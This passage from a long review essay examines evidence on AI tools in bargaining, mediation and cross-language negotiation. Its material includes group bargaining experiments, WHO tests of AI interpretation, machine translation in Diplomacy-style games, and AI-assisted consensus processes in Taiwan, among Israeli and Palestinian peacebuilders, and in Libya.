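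Only the delegate seemed to make groups better off. Access to it raised the share of available value that groups captured by 8.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the coach and 0.6 for the adviser. The p-value for the delegate's gain was 0.033, or 0.10 after correcting for testing three tools, so the gain could well be due to chance. The comparison groups also came from the earlier study. Zhu and colleagues checked that recruitment, pay and the game were the same, but they didn't randomly assign anyone to play without AI.

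The size of the gain is also a little suspicious. Adding 8.4 points to the earlier groups' 54% gives about 62%, slightly more than the AI achieved when it made every move, even though players in the delegate games let it make fewer than half of their offers. Humans and AI may complement each other, but the gain is at least as likely to be due to chance.

### Did people filter out the good offers?

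Zhu and colleagues argue that the adviser and coach failed because people could ignore or change the AI's ideas before they reached the other players. Some evidence supports this. With the coach, people drafted an offer first, and only 30.5% changed it after reading the feedback. When deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, they kept their first decision 96% of the time. People who asked the adviser for an offer changed its suggestion 29.4% of the time, more often making the trade smaller than larger. The AI also took about ten seconds of a 60-second turn to respond, which left less time to think over its advice.

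The trades that went through tell a more complicated story. Their average joint value was:

| Tool available | Offer made with AI | Offer made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 3.20 (158 trades) | 2.68 (157 trades) |
| Coach | 2.90 (157 trades) | 2.75 (200 trades) |
| Delegate | 3.29 (160 trades) | 3.11 (186 trades) |

Offers made with the adviser were almost as valuable as the delegate's, even after people edited some of them, and nearly the same number were accepted, so editing can't explain much of the gap between the two tools. Most of the gap comes from the offers people made by themselves, which were considerably better in the delegate games.

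One possible explanation is that the delegate improved the game for everybody. It may have shown people what a good trade looked like, or left them with chips that were easier to trade. Players who never used the delegate for an offer ended up with 21.6% more than players in the earlier groups without AI, and slightly more than those who did use it. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI wasn't exploiting people who played without help.

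But players chose whether to use the delegate. Strong bargainers, who would have earned more than average in any game, may have preferred to bargain themselves when the alternative was to give up control entirely. People who ignored the adviser did no better than the earlier groups, even though their games had just as many good AI offers, which suggests that such offers aren't enough to raise everyone's earnings. Zhu and colleagues accept that self-selection probably explains part of the 21.6%, which wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.054, or 0.16 after correction). They suggest requiring some players to delegate, which would separate the two explanations.

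For now, the experiment gives designers better evidence about users' preferences than about what works. Zhu and colleagues propose a compromise in which the AI makes a move unless its user vetoes it within a short time. This might keep the benefits of delegation while giving users a sense of control, although those who feel obliged to check every move will save little effort.

### What does it cost to be seen as an AI?

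Players in the chip game judged offers without knowing where they came from. People may be less generous when they believe they are bargaining with an AI. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) tested this in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* with 2,234 players, all of them human. They labelled some players "Human" and others "AI". Everyone could see the other players' labels but not their own.

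In each round, three players had up to two minutes to divide 12 points. Any two could make a deal, so two players might take six points each and leave the third with nothing, or all three might take four each. Groups kept the same members and labels for ten rounds, and one randomly chosen round determined their bonus.

In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned an average of £0.73 per round, about 18% less than the £0.88 average for players labelled as human. The difference began with the opening offers. When players labelled as human faced one opponent of each kind, they first offered 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". Players labelled as AI, who didn't know that others saw them that way, were nearly as biased against other "AIs".

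Godazgar and colleagues attribute 71% of the earnings gap to players labelled as AI getting worse terms within deals, and 29% to their being left out of deals. These players took part in 83.5% of final deals, compared with 88.2% for the others. Even when all three players agreed to a division, those labelled as AI received less. Counting deals, or even unanimous deals, would therefore not have revealed most of the disadvantage.

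Describing the AI as acting for a person barely helped. The gap was £0.16 per round in groups whose instructions described AI players as independent agents, and £0.15 in groups whose instructions described them as delegates of a human. The experiment could not quite rule out a small benefit from the delegate description. The gap did not clearly shrink over the ten rounds.

An AI sent to negotiate for someone might find better deals but be offered less because it is an AI. Hiding the AI would avoid this penalty but would deceive the other side. Real AI agents may also bargain differently from the humans who unknowingly stood in for them in this study, and people may become fairer towards AI as they get used to dealing with it. All the participants lived in the United States, and Godazgar and colleagues note that attitudes to artificial partners vary between countries.

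The penalty might also affect AI mediators. The sellers in the jersey dispute learned only afterwards that their mediator was an AI. If they had known from the start, they might have been less willing to listen to it, or perhaps more willing if they saw it as neutral. Hale and Gratch could test this by repeating the experiment with the mediator identified on screen as an AI.

### What do courts and online platforms show?

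Online dispute resolution, in which people handle a dispute through a website or app instead of in a courtroom, spread quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic. Much of it involves no AI. Supporters expected it to save money and give more people access to justice, but *Online Dispute Resolution of Low-Level Court Proceedings* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2023) concluded that these benefits lacked empirical proof.

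Danser and colleagues wanted to compare court cases that had access to an online platform with cases that didn't, but could not arrange this in either of two trials. Instead, they tested ways of encouraging people to use the platforms. One trial attracted a single participant in several months. In the other, postcards didn't persuade people to use the platform, but seemed to prompt more of them to resolve their traffic citations.

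A trial in India reached far more people and did involve a chatbot. For *The Impact of Online Dispute Resolution on the Judicial Outcomes in India*, Chandra, Chen and Nagarathinam (2025) worked with Sama, a company that runs online sessions of the Lok Adalats, India's forums for settling cases by conciliation. They randomly assigned 11,694 traffic cases to different kinds of help. Some people got the usual human agent on WhatsApp. Others got a chatbot, a recorded phone menu, or one of these followed by a human agent if they were unsatisfied.

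People who had only the chatbot viewed an average of 0.11 more pages than those who had only a human agent, and spent a similar amount of time on the site. Those who had the chatbot with a human as backup stayed significantly longer. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the chatbot increased engagement without slowing down the resolution of cases. But they measured how long people spent on the website, not how long their cases took, and people may have viewed extra pages because they were interested or because they were lost. The paper doesn't report how many cases settled with each kind of help. The trial is also weak evidence about mediation, since a driver asking how to deal with a traffic fine isn't arguing with another person, such as a seller.

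Making a legal process easier doesn't necessarily lead to more settlements. *Online Courts and the Expansion of Litigation* (Li, 2025) studied three Chinese cities that opened internet courts at different times and found that the number of lawsuits there rose substantially. When suing becomes easier, some people who would have settled or let the matter drop go to court instead. AI that helps people draft claims might have the same effect, even if another AI is available to mediate.

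Courts remain cautious. Singapore has adopted generative AI earlier than many countries, but according to the University of Oxford, its courts still used AI only to manage cases as of March 2026. The Singapore Judiciary's *New Generative AI-powered Case Summarisation Tool to Help Small Claims Tribunals Users* describes software that summarises documents for magistrates and for people without lawyers, building on an earlier translation service. Neither tool proposes a settlement. In Canada, AI mediation of family cases by the courts is still only a proposal. CBA National Magazine's *Le bien-fondé de la médiation judiciaire assistée par IA* (2026), an opinion piece published in August, argues that nearly everything needed already exists except the will to go ahead. The technology may well exist, but there is no evidence that it would help divorcing couples settle.

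*Online Dispute Resolution* (Hakimov, 2026), registered in July, is a planned experiment in which people divide 100 points, and each has a private sum to fall back on if they fail to agree. Some will bargain in the ordinary way. Others will submit requests through an online system. Depending on the version, they can revise a request, or an algorithm steps in when the two requests are incompatible. The study should measure the right outcomes: how often people agree, on what terms and how much each side earns.

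## Does machine translation help people agree across languages?

Nearly everyone in the experiments so far could read what the other side wrote, but delegates at an international meeting often can't. An AI that translates for them may affect whether they agree, even if it doesn't propose terms. It could make negotiation possible between people who otherwise couldn't talk, but it could also introduce mistakes that neither side notices.

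Suppose two governments are negotiating over a fishery where one of them catches 1,000 tonnes a year. That government offers to cut its catch by 70%, leaving 300 tonnes, but the software translates this as a cut to 70%, leaving 700. The other government rejects an offer it would have welcomed. If the software instead translates "to 70%" as "by 70%", the other government may sign at once and find out a year later that the two sides never agreed, yet a study that counted settlements would record the deal as a success.

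Interpreters at the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, caught an AI system making the first of these mistakes in a speech about maternal mortality. Their 2025 test, described in WHO's *Report on WORDLY AI Interpretation*, measured accuracy. Whether translation helps people agree is a separate question, because people can reach a deal using a clumsy translation, and even a fluent translation can get a crucial word wrong.

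### How accurately does AI interpret speeches?

WHO's technical departments had asked whether AI could keep their meetings multilingual when money was short. The interpreters chose to test Wordly, a commercial system that translates speech in three steps:

1. Speech recognition turns the speaker's words into text.
2. Machine translation turns the text into another language.
3. A synthetic voice reads the translation aloud.

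Each step works from the output of the one before, so an early mistake usually remains in the final output. The system turned Greece into "Chris" and Haiti into "Heidy" in every language, probably because it misheard the names in the first step. When the delegate of Bangladesh ended with the national slogan, "Joy Bangla", the software mistook it in the second step for the name of the person chairing the meeting, and in languages with grammatical gender it referred to the chair as a woman. The synthetic voice added further errors, such as garbled figures and Arabic vowels that changed the meaning of words.

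Some mistakes could have caused a diplomatic incident. When Spain's delegate referred to terrorist attacks by Hamas, the system's written transcript named the United States instead of Hamas, and the Arabic audio said "Ifer", which means nothing. A human interpreter who misses a name can leave it out or use the person's title, but the software did neither.

The machine translation was also slow, sometimes lagging more than 32 seconds behind the speaker, compared with five at most for a typical human interpreter. It sometimes left the last sentences of a speech untranslated. In a negotiation, a delay that long could make a delegate miss the moment to object.

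The testers used 18 speeches from the World Health Assembly of May 2024, three in each of WHO's six official languages. The system interpreted each speech into the other five languages, which made 90 interpretations. Graders divided these into segments of a sentence or two and gave each segment 1 point if it was good, 0.5 if poor and 0 if unacceptable. They marked down style and delivery only where these affected the meaning.

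The 90 interpretations scored 46% on average, against a pass mark of 75%. Scores ranged from 5% to 83%, and only one interpretation, of an Australian speech in French, reached the pass mark. All 90 contained at least one "reputational risk", meaning an error that could, for example, expose a speaker to ridicule or have political consequences. Under the testers' rules, one such error disqualified an interpretation, so the Australian speech failed too.

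Scores averaged 48% when the speaker's language was set in advance, slightly better than the 40% when the system had to detect it. The system often took a sentence or two to detect a change of language. It also sometimes interpreted the English-speaking chair's words into English, and the result was not always accurate.

The speaker mattered more than the language. The delegates of Russia and Uzbekistan both spoke Russian at about the same speed, but the Russian speech averaged 52% across the five target languages and the Uzbek one 17%. The Uzbek delegate had a strong accent and the chair interrupted the speech, which may explain much of the gap. Two speeches can't establish a pattern, but if accents do make such a difference, delegates who have to use a second language will be understood less well than native speakers. An AI interpreter could then put some countries at a disadvantage in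 a negotiation while appearing neutral.

### How far can we trust these grades?

Most of the graders worked in WHO's language services, so they had a professional stake in the result. One current and one former teacher of interpreting at the University of Geneva helped them. The graders also picked speeches with known difficulties. Half were very fast, and 15 of the 18 included cultural references. But the speeches came from a real assembly, where interpreters face such difficulties all the time.

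The bigger problem is that nobody graded human interpreters the same way, so we can't tell how far behind them the AI was. Professionals might also lose points on a fast speech full of figures, and some might fail a test in which one embarrassing error means disqualification. Bias could have affected whether a grader called a sentence poor or unacceptable, but it can't explain errors such as the AI changing "Haiti" to "Heidy".

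The results also come from testing one product, Wordly, at one time. WHO mentions that another international organisation got very similar results with KUDO, a competing system, so Wordly wasn't unusually bad. But the WHO team had seen AI interpretation improve over the previous two years, and it intended the scores as a baseline for later tests. The scores are therefore weak evidence about the best systems at the end of 2026.

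### Can a fluent translation change the message?

Mishearing matters less when an AI works from a written text, but the translation can still differ from a professional's in ways that affect how the other side reacts. In *A tale of two ‘contexts’*, Gao and Wang (2026) compared human interpreters with ChatGPT-4o on 16 Chinese speeches to the UN General Assembly between 2008 and 2023. They told the AI about the speaker's position, the audience and the political background to give it some of the knowledge that interpreters bring to the job.

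Asia Research News' *Lingnan University study*, a press release about the research, gives several examples. Chinese sentences often omit the subject, and the interpreters tended to supply one. Where an interpreter said "Vaccination is our powerful weapon against COVID-19", ChatGPT-4o wrote "Vaccines are a powerful weapon against the pandemic". The interpreters were also more likely to say that countries "should" or "need to" do something, while the AI used "must" more often.

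ChatGPT-4o and interpreters differed similarly on metaphors. ChatGPT-4o reduced 52.6% of culturally specific metaphors to their literal meaning. In one speech, it left out an image of people travelling in the same boat, which the interpreter kept. Interpreters kept a metaphor's image and conveyed its meaning in 31.6% of cases. These percentages match 10 and 6 out of 19, so the sample of metaphors may have been very small.

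Gao and Wang see the interpreters' changes as a sign that the interpreters understood the speakers' aims. They say the interpreters adjusted the language to support the speakers' ideological position, while the AI diluted that position. But a delegate from a rival country might prefer the diluted version. Gao and Wang found that the two kinds of translation differ, but they didn't test how listeners responded to either, so we don't know which would make agreement more likely.

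The differences could matter even more in a negotiated text, because diplomats sometimes leave wording vague on purpose so that both sides can accept it. For example, a government might accept "border controls must be strengthened" but refuse "we need to strengthen border controls", because only the second commits it to act. In a similar sentence from one of the speeches, the human interpreter added "we", while ChatGPT-4o left open who would have to act. The AI preserved that ambiguity better, although it made the obligation sound stronger by using "must".

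Speeches are meant to persuade, so an interpreter may reasonably fill such gaps. In a draft treaty, however, filling a gap could undo a compromise, and leaving it open in one language but not in another could cause a dispute later. Gao and Wang's results suggest that negotiators should check who has to act, and how strong the obligation is, in every language version. The results don't show whether humans or AI would make fewer mistakes translating a treaty.

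In a comparison more favourable to AI, *Can artificial intelligence mirror the human's emotions?* found that machines interpreting press conference speech from Chinese into English conveyed sentiment about as well as people did. Sentiment was measured with software that counts words associated with emotions. This can detect whether a translation has become colder or angrier overall, but not whether the anger is still directed at the same country.

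### What do international organisations allow?

WHO permits AI interpretation only in internal staff meetings. Even there, its interpreters recommend having someone present who understands the languages and can catch serious misunderstandings.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, takes a similar view. Its *Report on the challenges and opportunities of the use of AI-powered interpretation* (2025) describes trials of two commercial systems in informal meetings in 2023 and 2024. Delegates found the systems acceptable for general information in most languages, though not in Arabic. ITU judged the quality too low for formal meetings that involve negotiation or building consensus. ITU didn't formally score the systems, so this is weaker evidence than WHO's grades, but it includes the opinions of people who had to rely on the translation.

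AI interpretation is attractive partly because of its price. ITU put the cost of testing it at about $150–300 per hour for all language combinations together, and said it was much cheaper than human interpretation. ITU planned to use AI mainly in meetings that would otherwise have no interpretation. Even a flawed translation may help people who couldn't otherwise follow those meetings, as long as they know it is unreliable and no decision depends on it.

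The report cited market studies suggesting that most of the current problems would disappear within two years. ITU's working group on languages tried the technology again at its own meeting in January 2026. According to ITU's account of the meeting, delegates welcomed the improvements but still considered the quality too low for formal meetings and technical vocabulary.

The UN already uses AI for translation. Its spokesperson, Stéphane Dujarric, said in November 2026 that this was "always, always with a human in the loop", though he acknowledged that technology had led the UN to cut some posts. Abdellaoui (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence at UN*, worries about how effective this human check will be. She writes that posts in the language services stay empty when people retire, while the remaining staff have to meet higher productivity standards and take responsibility for more machine output.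 Her article is an opinion piece and doesn't show that errors have increased. But people who check more pages in the same time will probably miss more errors, and a single wrong word in a resolution can matter.

### Do better translations lead to better coordination?

If translation quality scores predicted how well people would work together, organisations could choose the system with the highest score. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae, 2026) used a game to test whether the scores do predict this. Seven copies of an LLM, Gemma 4, and no humans, played the European powers in Welfare Diplomacy, a version of the board game Diplomacy.

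Each year, a player in this game earns one point for every supply centre it controls, minus one for every military unit it has. A player with five centres and three units earns two points, and would earn four if it disbanded two of the units. Everyone therefore gains from disarming, but a player that disarms alone is easy to attack. The players could exchange private messages before each move to make agreements about disarming.

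England, Italy, Russia and Turkey always wrote in English. Germany, France and Austria wrote in German, French or Arabic, depending on the game, and one of five small language models translated between the two groups. The researchers ran five games with each combination of language and translator, 75 games in all. They measured coordination by counting failed orders and conflicts, in which several units tried to occupy the same place.

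The translations varied a lot in quality. On a standard automatic measure called COMETQE, the worst translator averaged 55 in Arabic and the best averaged 82 in French. Yet the scores barely predicted how many orders failed or how many conflicts occurred. The explanation may lie in which errors the measure picks up:

| Translation error | Cases found | Correlation with quality score | Correlation with failed orders | Correlation with conflicts |
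|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a phrase like "here is the translation" | 2,142 | −0.93 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Changes a year or other four-digit number | 79 | −0.89 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Changes an abbreviation from the map or rules | 2,216 | −0.45 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Turns "disarmament" into "armament" | 46 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

Translators that added a useless opening phrase got much lower quality scores, although players could ignore the phrase. Turning "disarmament" into "armament" makes an offer of peace look like a plan for war, but such reversals had no clear relationship with the quality score. Games with more of them had significantly more failed orders and conflicts.

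Mohammed and colleagues emphasise that these are only correlations. A correlation of 0.34 means that the reversals account for about 12% of the variation in conflicts between games, and translators that made this mistake may have made others that caused the conflicts. The translators were also given no information about the game. A system given the context that it was translating disarmament talks might be less likely to confuse the two words, and larger models would probably make fewer such errors even without this context.

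Compared with games in which everyone used the same language, translation tended to increase failed orders and conflicts when the second language was Arabic or French, but reduce them when it was German. The German-to-English translations were often more formal than the originals, which may have made the players sound more committed to their agreements, but the link between formality and coordination wasn't statistically significant. The players' average welfare changed little whichever translator they used, so translation errors seem to have affected how the games went more than how well the players did.

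The same team ran a second test, this time with human readers. Four models translated 360 short English texts, each about one person, into Arabic, Russian and Romanian, and native speakers counted the people in each translation. They counted correctly about 78% of the time with EuroLLM, which had the highest or joint-highest quality score in all three languages, and 88% of the time with Gemma 3, which scored slightly lower or about the same. Most errors came from translations that switched between "he" and "she" or between masculine and feminine nouns, so that one person looked like two.

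Mohammed and colleagues cite news reports of authorities rejecting asylum applications because software had translated "I" as "we", which made it look as if the applicant was applying for several people. The same mistake in a contract or a ceasefire might mislead a reader about how many parties had made a promise.

### Would an AI delegate bargain the same way in another language?

An AI delegate could negotiate in the other side's language without a translator, but it may not follow the same instructions in the same way in each language. Eom and Khandwekar (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, had two copies of Gemini 3.6 Flash haggle over 12 second-hand goods and rentals, in either English or Korean. The items, price targets and rules were identical. The Korean negotiations ended in a deal 77.3% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the English ones.

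The difference between English and Korean depended on the buyer's instructions. Buyers told to be cooperative reached a deal 98.6% of the time in both languages. Buyers given no instructions about their manner reached one in 25.0% of English negotiations and 73.6% of Korean ones. In Korean, sellers made larger concessions and softened their refusals more often, and the agreed prices were closer to what the buyer wanted.

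The translation of the instructions may explain part of the gap, since an order to be headstrong might sound milder in Korean. When Eom and Khandwekar repeated the experiment with another model, Qwen3.7 Flash, the gap shrank to 13.9 percentage points, and the true gap could be close to zero. They warn that the results show how these models behave, not how Korean speakers bargain. But if a company used the same delegate in several countries, its customers could get different deals depending on the language they chose.

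### What happened when people used translation tools?

The largest study of people measured trade on eBay, which in 2014 replaced the software that translated listing titles between English and Spanish. Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2019), in *Does machine translation affect international trade?*, found that this change increased exports through the site by 10.9%. Each sale counts as a settlement between a buyer and a seller, and these sales involved real money.

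The improvement in translation quality was modest. Dizikes reports in *When machine learning packs an economic punch* that experts found 90% of the new Spanish titles acceptable, compared with 82% of the old ones. Sales rose more for products with longer titles, as we would expect if better translation caused the increase. The old titles had already been translated by another tool, Bing Translator, so the effect of having translation at all was probably larger.

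Translation helped eBay shoppers understand what was for sale. A shopper who learns that a listing is for a wool coat in the right size may need no further persuasion, but two governments in a dispute over fishing rights may understand each other perfectly and still disagree. Brynjolfsson told Dizikes that people shouldn't generalise too much from the eBay case, because the company had to change little else to benefit from the new software.

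A small experiment came closer to a joint decision. Zhang, Owusu and colleagues (2022), in *Facilitating Global Team Meetings Between Language-Based Subgroups*, formed 20 teams of two native English speakers and two native Mandarin speakers, all at an American university. Each team had to choose the best of four candidates for a research job. As in the hidden profile tasks that researchers have used to test AI facilitators, each member had different information. The team's choice was supposed to depend only on the number of qualifications:

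| Candidate | Known to the Mandarin speakers | Known to the English speakers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Chen | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Alex | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Taylor | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The Mandarin speakers' information favoured Yang and the English speakers' favoured Alex, so each pair had to look beyond its own favourite to see that Chen was best. Each pair first discussed the candidates by text in its own language for 15 minutes. In half of the teams, the pairs then had 10 minutes to read each other's conversations, with the Mandarin machine-translated into English. Finally, all four members of each team chatted by text in English for 15 minutes.

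Four of the ten teams with access to the conversations chose Chen, compared with none of the other ten. If the exchange had made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur about 9% of the time, so the result is promising but uncertain. Members of the teams with translations also found the other pair clearer and more trustworthy. They backed their claims with evidence more often, which may have helped them notice that the facts didn't favour the candidate they had started with.

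The experiment can't show how much of this was due to the translation, because the other teams exchanged nothing before the meeting. The first group had an extra ten minutes with the material and learned how their partners saw the problem, and the Mandarin speakers read the English conversations untranslated. A study could isolate the effect of translation by giving both kinds of team the same notes but translating them for only one. Comparing machine translations with human ones would show whether the quality of the translation mattered.

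Even with the translations, most teams chose the wrong candidate, and they were nearly as confident as the teams that chose correctly. Feeling that you understand the other side seems to be a poor guide to whether you have the facts you need, which is a problem when people judge a tool by how clear the conversation felt.

The English speakers rated the translated conversations 4.5 out of 7 for ease of understanding, while the Mandarin speakers rated the English originals 5.9. Zhang and colleagues suggest that imperfect translations may be good enough for preparation because they show people what the other side is thinking about, and people can ask about anything unclear at the meeting. Translation software also has more time to process a written record than live speech, and can use the whole conversation to work out what each message means.

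People at the meeting could clear up the confusion by asking questions only because they all spoke English. Two delegations with no common language would have to ask their questions through the software that had caused the confusion. They could still exchange machine-translated position papers beforehand and use human interpreters for the negotiation. This would save money on the papers, where mistakes are easiest to correct.

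## What happened when these tools were used in real politics and peace work?

Most experiments on these tools have no consequences after the participants log off. But governments, peace groups and the UN have also tried some of the tools in real disputes, from taxi rules in Taiwan to the war in Gaza. Several of these efforts produced statements that people on opposing sides supported. It's much harder to show that the tools caused the agreement, or that anyone in power acted on it.

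### Taiwan's consensus on Uber

In 2014, protesters in Taiwan occupied government buildings for more than three weeks over a trade deal with China. Afterwards, the government invited g0v, a community of volunteer programmers who had helped the protesters, to build a better way of consulting the public. g0v created vTaiwan, which combined online discussion on Polis with face-to-face meetings.

One of its first topics, in the summer of 2015, was how to regulate Uber, which taxi drivers accused of competing unfairly. Moats and Tseng report in *Sorting a Public?* that 1,737 people cast 47,539 votes on 196 comments in a month. They split into a group that favoured Uber and a group about twice as large that opposed it. But seven comments won almost universal approval, according to MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018). One said that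 the government "should set up a fair regulatory regime", and another that private passenger vehicles should be registered.

Uber, the taxi trade and government ministries then discussed these points at a live-streamed meeting. According to Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber*, Uber agreed to encourage its drivers to get professional licences and to review its insurance with the transport ministry. A taxi drivers' association said it was willing to work with Uber's taxi service on terms both sides accepted. In May 2016, the government agreed to ratify the points of consensus. Under the new rules, taxis no longer had to be yellow, and high-end services could take bookings through an app if they didn't undercut existing taxis.

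The conflict continued despite the consensus. In a July 2016 conversation published on SayIt (2016), Audrey Tang, a programmer who had helped moderate the meeting, said that the new government had adopted measures against Uber that weren't part of the consensus, including an attempt to cancel the company's permission to invest in Taiwan. That November, Fortune (2016) reported, transport authorities said they would ask Apple and Google to remove Uber's apps from their stores. More than a year after vTaiwan had consulted the public about Uber, the company responded with an open letter urging the president to let the people decide.

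A truce in early 2017 let Uber operate through car rental firms, but in 2019 the transport ministry banned rental firms from charging for single trips. AmCham Taiwan's *Uber Stays in Taiwan, But at a Price* (2020), an article from a business association sympathetic to Uber, attributes the ban to pressure from the taxi industry shortly before a close election. Uber then joined a government taxi programme, with licensed drivers and fares almost the same as ordinary taxi fares.

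This outcome is fairly close to the rules of 2016, so the consultation may have identified terms that both sides could eventually accept. But reaching it took fines, threats and an election. Former Uber manager Likai Gu told AmCham Taiwan that the taxi firms had never stopped objecting to Uber's lower prices. Approval of "a fair regulatory regime" hadn't settled whether it would let Uber charge less.

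### Did Polis create the agreement or find it?

According to MIT Technology Review, participants gradually rewrote their comments to win votes from the other side. If so, the process produced at least some new wording. But participants voted only once on each comment, so the votes can't show whether anyone changed their mind.

The daily records that Moats and Tseng analysed suggest that some of the agreement existed from the start. By the third day, the software had sorted everyone into two camps, yet many comments had approving votes from both. Their maps leave out negative votes, so they may understate the division. A moderator had also posted sample opinions about two weeks before official voting began, including one that drivers should be able to work for different taxi companies. One of the seven final consensus statements was nearly the same, that drivers should be allowed to join multiple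 fleets and platforms.

Finding agreement that already exists can still be useful. Taiwan's finance ministry decided around 2011 to legalise online alcohol sales, but by late 2015 it had made no progress on the rules in its talks with alcohol merchants, e-commerce platforms and groups worried that children could easily buy alcohol. About 450 people then discussed the question on vTaiwan, and within weeks they had recommended that customers pay by credit card and collect their purchases from convenience stores. Colin Megill, a co-founder of Polis, said the problem was that nobody had known the two sides were "basically willing to give the opposing side what it wanted".

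The government put the recommendations into a draft bill in April 2016. A new administration took office the following month and withdrew all pending bills, and the alcohol bill never became law.

### What became of vTaiwan?

By August 2018, vTaiwan's website listed 26 cases, and its organisers reported that 80% had led to "decisive government action". Nobody compared these cases with similar issues that went through ordinary consultations. The government also used vTaiwan only for questions about the digital economy, where Tang said there are often only a few early adopters, and not for harder tests such as pension reform.

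Claims about how many people took part also need care. MIT Technology Review reported that 200,000 people had taken part in vTaiwan discussions by 2018, but Democracy Technologies gives the same number as the size of vTaiwan's mailing list in 2020. Fewer than 2,000 people voted in the best-known vTaiwan case.

Jason Hsu, a former legislator who helped create vTaiwan, said that nobody had used it for a major decision since 2018. Noveck quotes him in *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?* and points to a similar disappointment in Madrid, where residents submitted 28,000 proposals to an online platform and only one became policy.

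The Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, says on its page *vTaiwan* that a government office runs the process and that officials from the relevant agencies must take part. People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* describes a much smaller operation, with five to seven active volunteers, no direct government support and about 50 participants per event. The volunteers say that Taiwan's human rights commission used some of their feedback in its recommendations on a draft AI law, but they have no figures on how many policies they have influenced.

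They have also begun using LLMs to summarise opinions and tone down emotional wording, with mixed results. In a discussion about fraud, one participant used a Mandarin word that can mean either an ordinary driver or someone who collects cash for criminals. The AI replaced it with a phrase meaning "basic labor of the fraud gangsters", which confused other participants.

### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

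People who used AI to look for common ground during the war in Gaza had much more at stake. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a project with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society organisations. From April to July 2024, Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel held separate dialogues, with around 100 people in total. Around 120 people then took part in a joint dialogue.

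Each dialogue had four steps:

1. Participants wrote anonymous answers to questions on Remesh and voted on a sample of other people's answers. The software predicted the votes they hadn't cast.
2. An algorithm picked out answers that seemed to have support on every side.
3. A GPT-4 model combined these into a short list of clearly worded statements, which native speakers checked and corrected.
4. Participants voted on the final statements, with no predicted votes.

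The main score for each statement was its level of support in the group that liked it least. Suppose one statement is supported by 99%, 95% and 60% of the three groups, and another by 80% of each. The first scores 60 and the second 80, so the second ranks higher. Polis instead multiplies the groups' figures, which would put the first slightly ahead, by 0.56 to 0.51. Taking the minimum protects the least satisfied group more, and no group gains influence by sending more people.

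The participants agreed on five demands to world leaders, each with at least 90% support on every side. They also ranked the demands, which earned one point for each first place, half a point for each second, a third of a point for each third and so on. "An immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages" averaged 0.88 points, so at least three quarters of the rankings, with the three sides weighted equally, must have put it first. The participants also agreed on five messages to people in the region, each with at least 84% support on every side. The lowest figure was for demanding an end to "occupation and settlement expansion", and the highest, 96%, was for recognising both peoples' right to self-determination.

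These are impressive numbers for wartime, but everyone involved was a peacebuilder who had chosen to take part. The separate dialogues had already shown that all three groups valued peace, equality and human life. Nobody voted on the final statements before the process began, so the results show high endorsement but not whether views converged. Konya and colleagues also acknowledge that methods like theirs tend to favour bland statements, which may be too vague to base a peace agreement on.

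The clearest example of new agreement came from a conversation between people. Israeli participants had said that the other side must not justify the attack of 7 October 2023. When a small group of Israeli and Palestinian organisers reviewed this, some worried that it would stop anyone from discussing why the attack had happened. They worked out a distinction between explaining what caused the attack and justifying it as morally right, and only the latter would be unacceptable. This distinction proved useful for the rest of the process.

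The AI mainly saved time. Konya and colleagues estimate that in a few hours it did the kind of drafting that can take political negotiators months. Machine translation also let people take part in Hebrew, Arabic or English. The estimate comes from the people who ran the project, including one employee each from Remesh and the Alliance. They call their paper a case study rather than research and acknowledge that there was no control group.

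The demands became a joint letter for the Alliance to use in its advocacy. The paper doesn't report any government changing its policy in response.

### A thousand Libyans in one chat

The UN has used Remesh for peace work since 2020. According to Konya and colleagues, it had run more than 60 online dialogues by early 2025, in countries including Libya, Yemen, Iraq and Haiti. The dialogues mostly give a mediator a quick picture of public opinion, and the participants don't negotiate a text.

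In January 2021, Stephanie Williams, then the UN's acting envoy to Libya, put questions to 1,000 Libyans in one of these chats. According to the UN mission's own report, *ASRSG Williams conducts digital dialogue with 1000 Libyans* (UNSMIL, 2021), 76% favoured national elections that December and 69% wanted a unified interim government until then. All the participants supported the ceasefire signed three months earlier. Williams promised to consider their answers.

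EnterpriseAM, a business news outlet, reported that the UN had taken Libyans' answers from such dialogues into the ceasefire talks and presented them as "the mass opinion of the public". In ICIP's *Peace in the Digital Age*, Williams claims only that AI summaries of people's positions helped put pressure on politicians to acknowledge popular opinion. This is plausible, since it's harder for a politician to claim that nobody wants an election when a mediator has fresh figures. But Williams was also working with a 75-member forum of Libyans from different regions, tribes and political camps, which the Atlantic Council describes as the centre of her approach, so we can't separate the effect of the chats from that of her other work.

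The elections didn't take place. In 2026, nearly 6,000 people responded to an ordinary online survey run by the UN mission. UNSMIL's *Structured Dialogue drew on ideas from thousands of Libyans* reports that 90% still considered elections necessary and 79% named the unwillingness of those in power as an obstacle. The main problem was never a lack of public support for elections, so a better tool for measuring that support couldn't have solved it.

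### AI for diplomats and students

Diplomats also use AI to prepare for negotiations. The Belfer Center's *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (2025) lists drafting speeches, analysing videos of UN Security Council debates and simulating negotiations among current uses. One of the more concrete examples comes from UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, which 193 countries negotiated during the pandemic. A public consultation on the draft drew 55,000 comments. Gabriela Ramos, who led the work at UNESCO, said her team used AI to integrate the comments.

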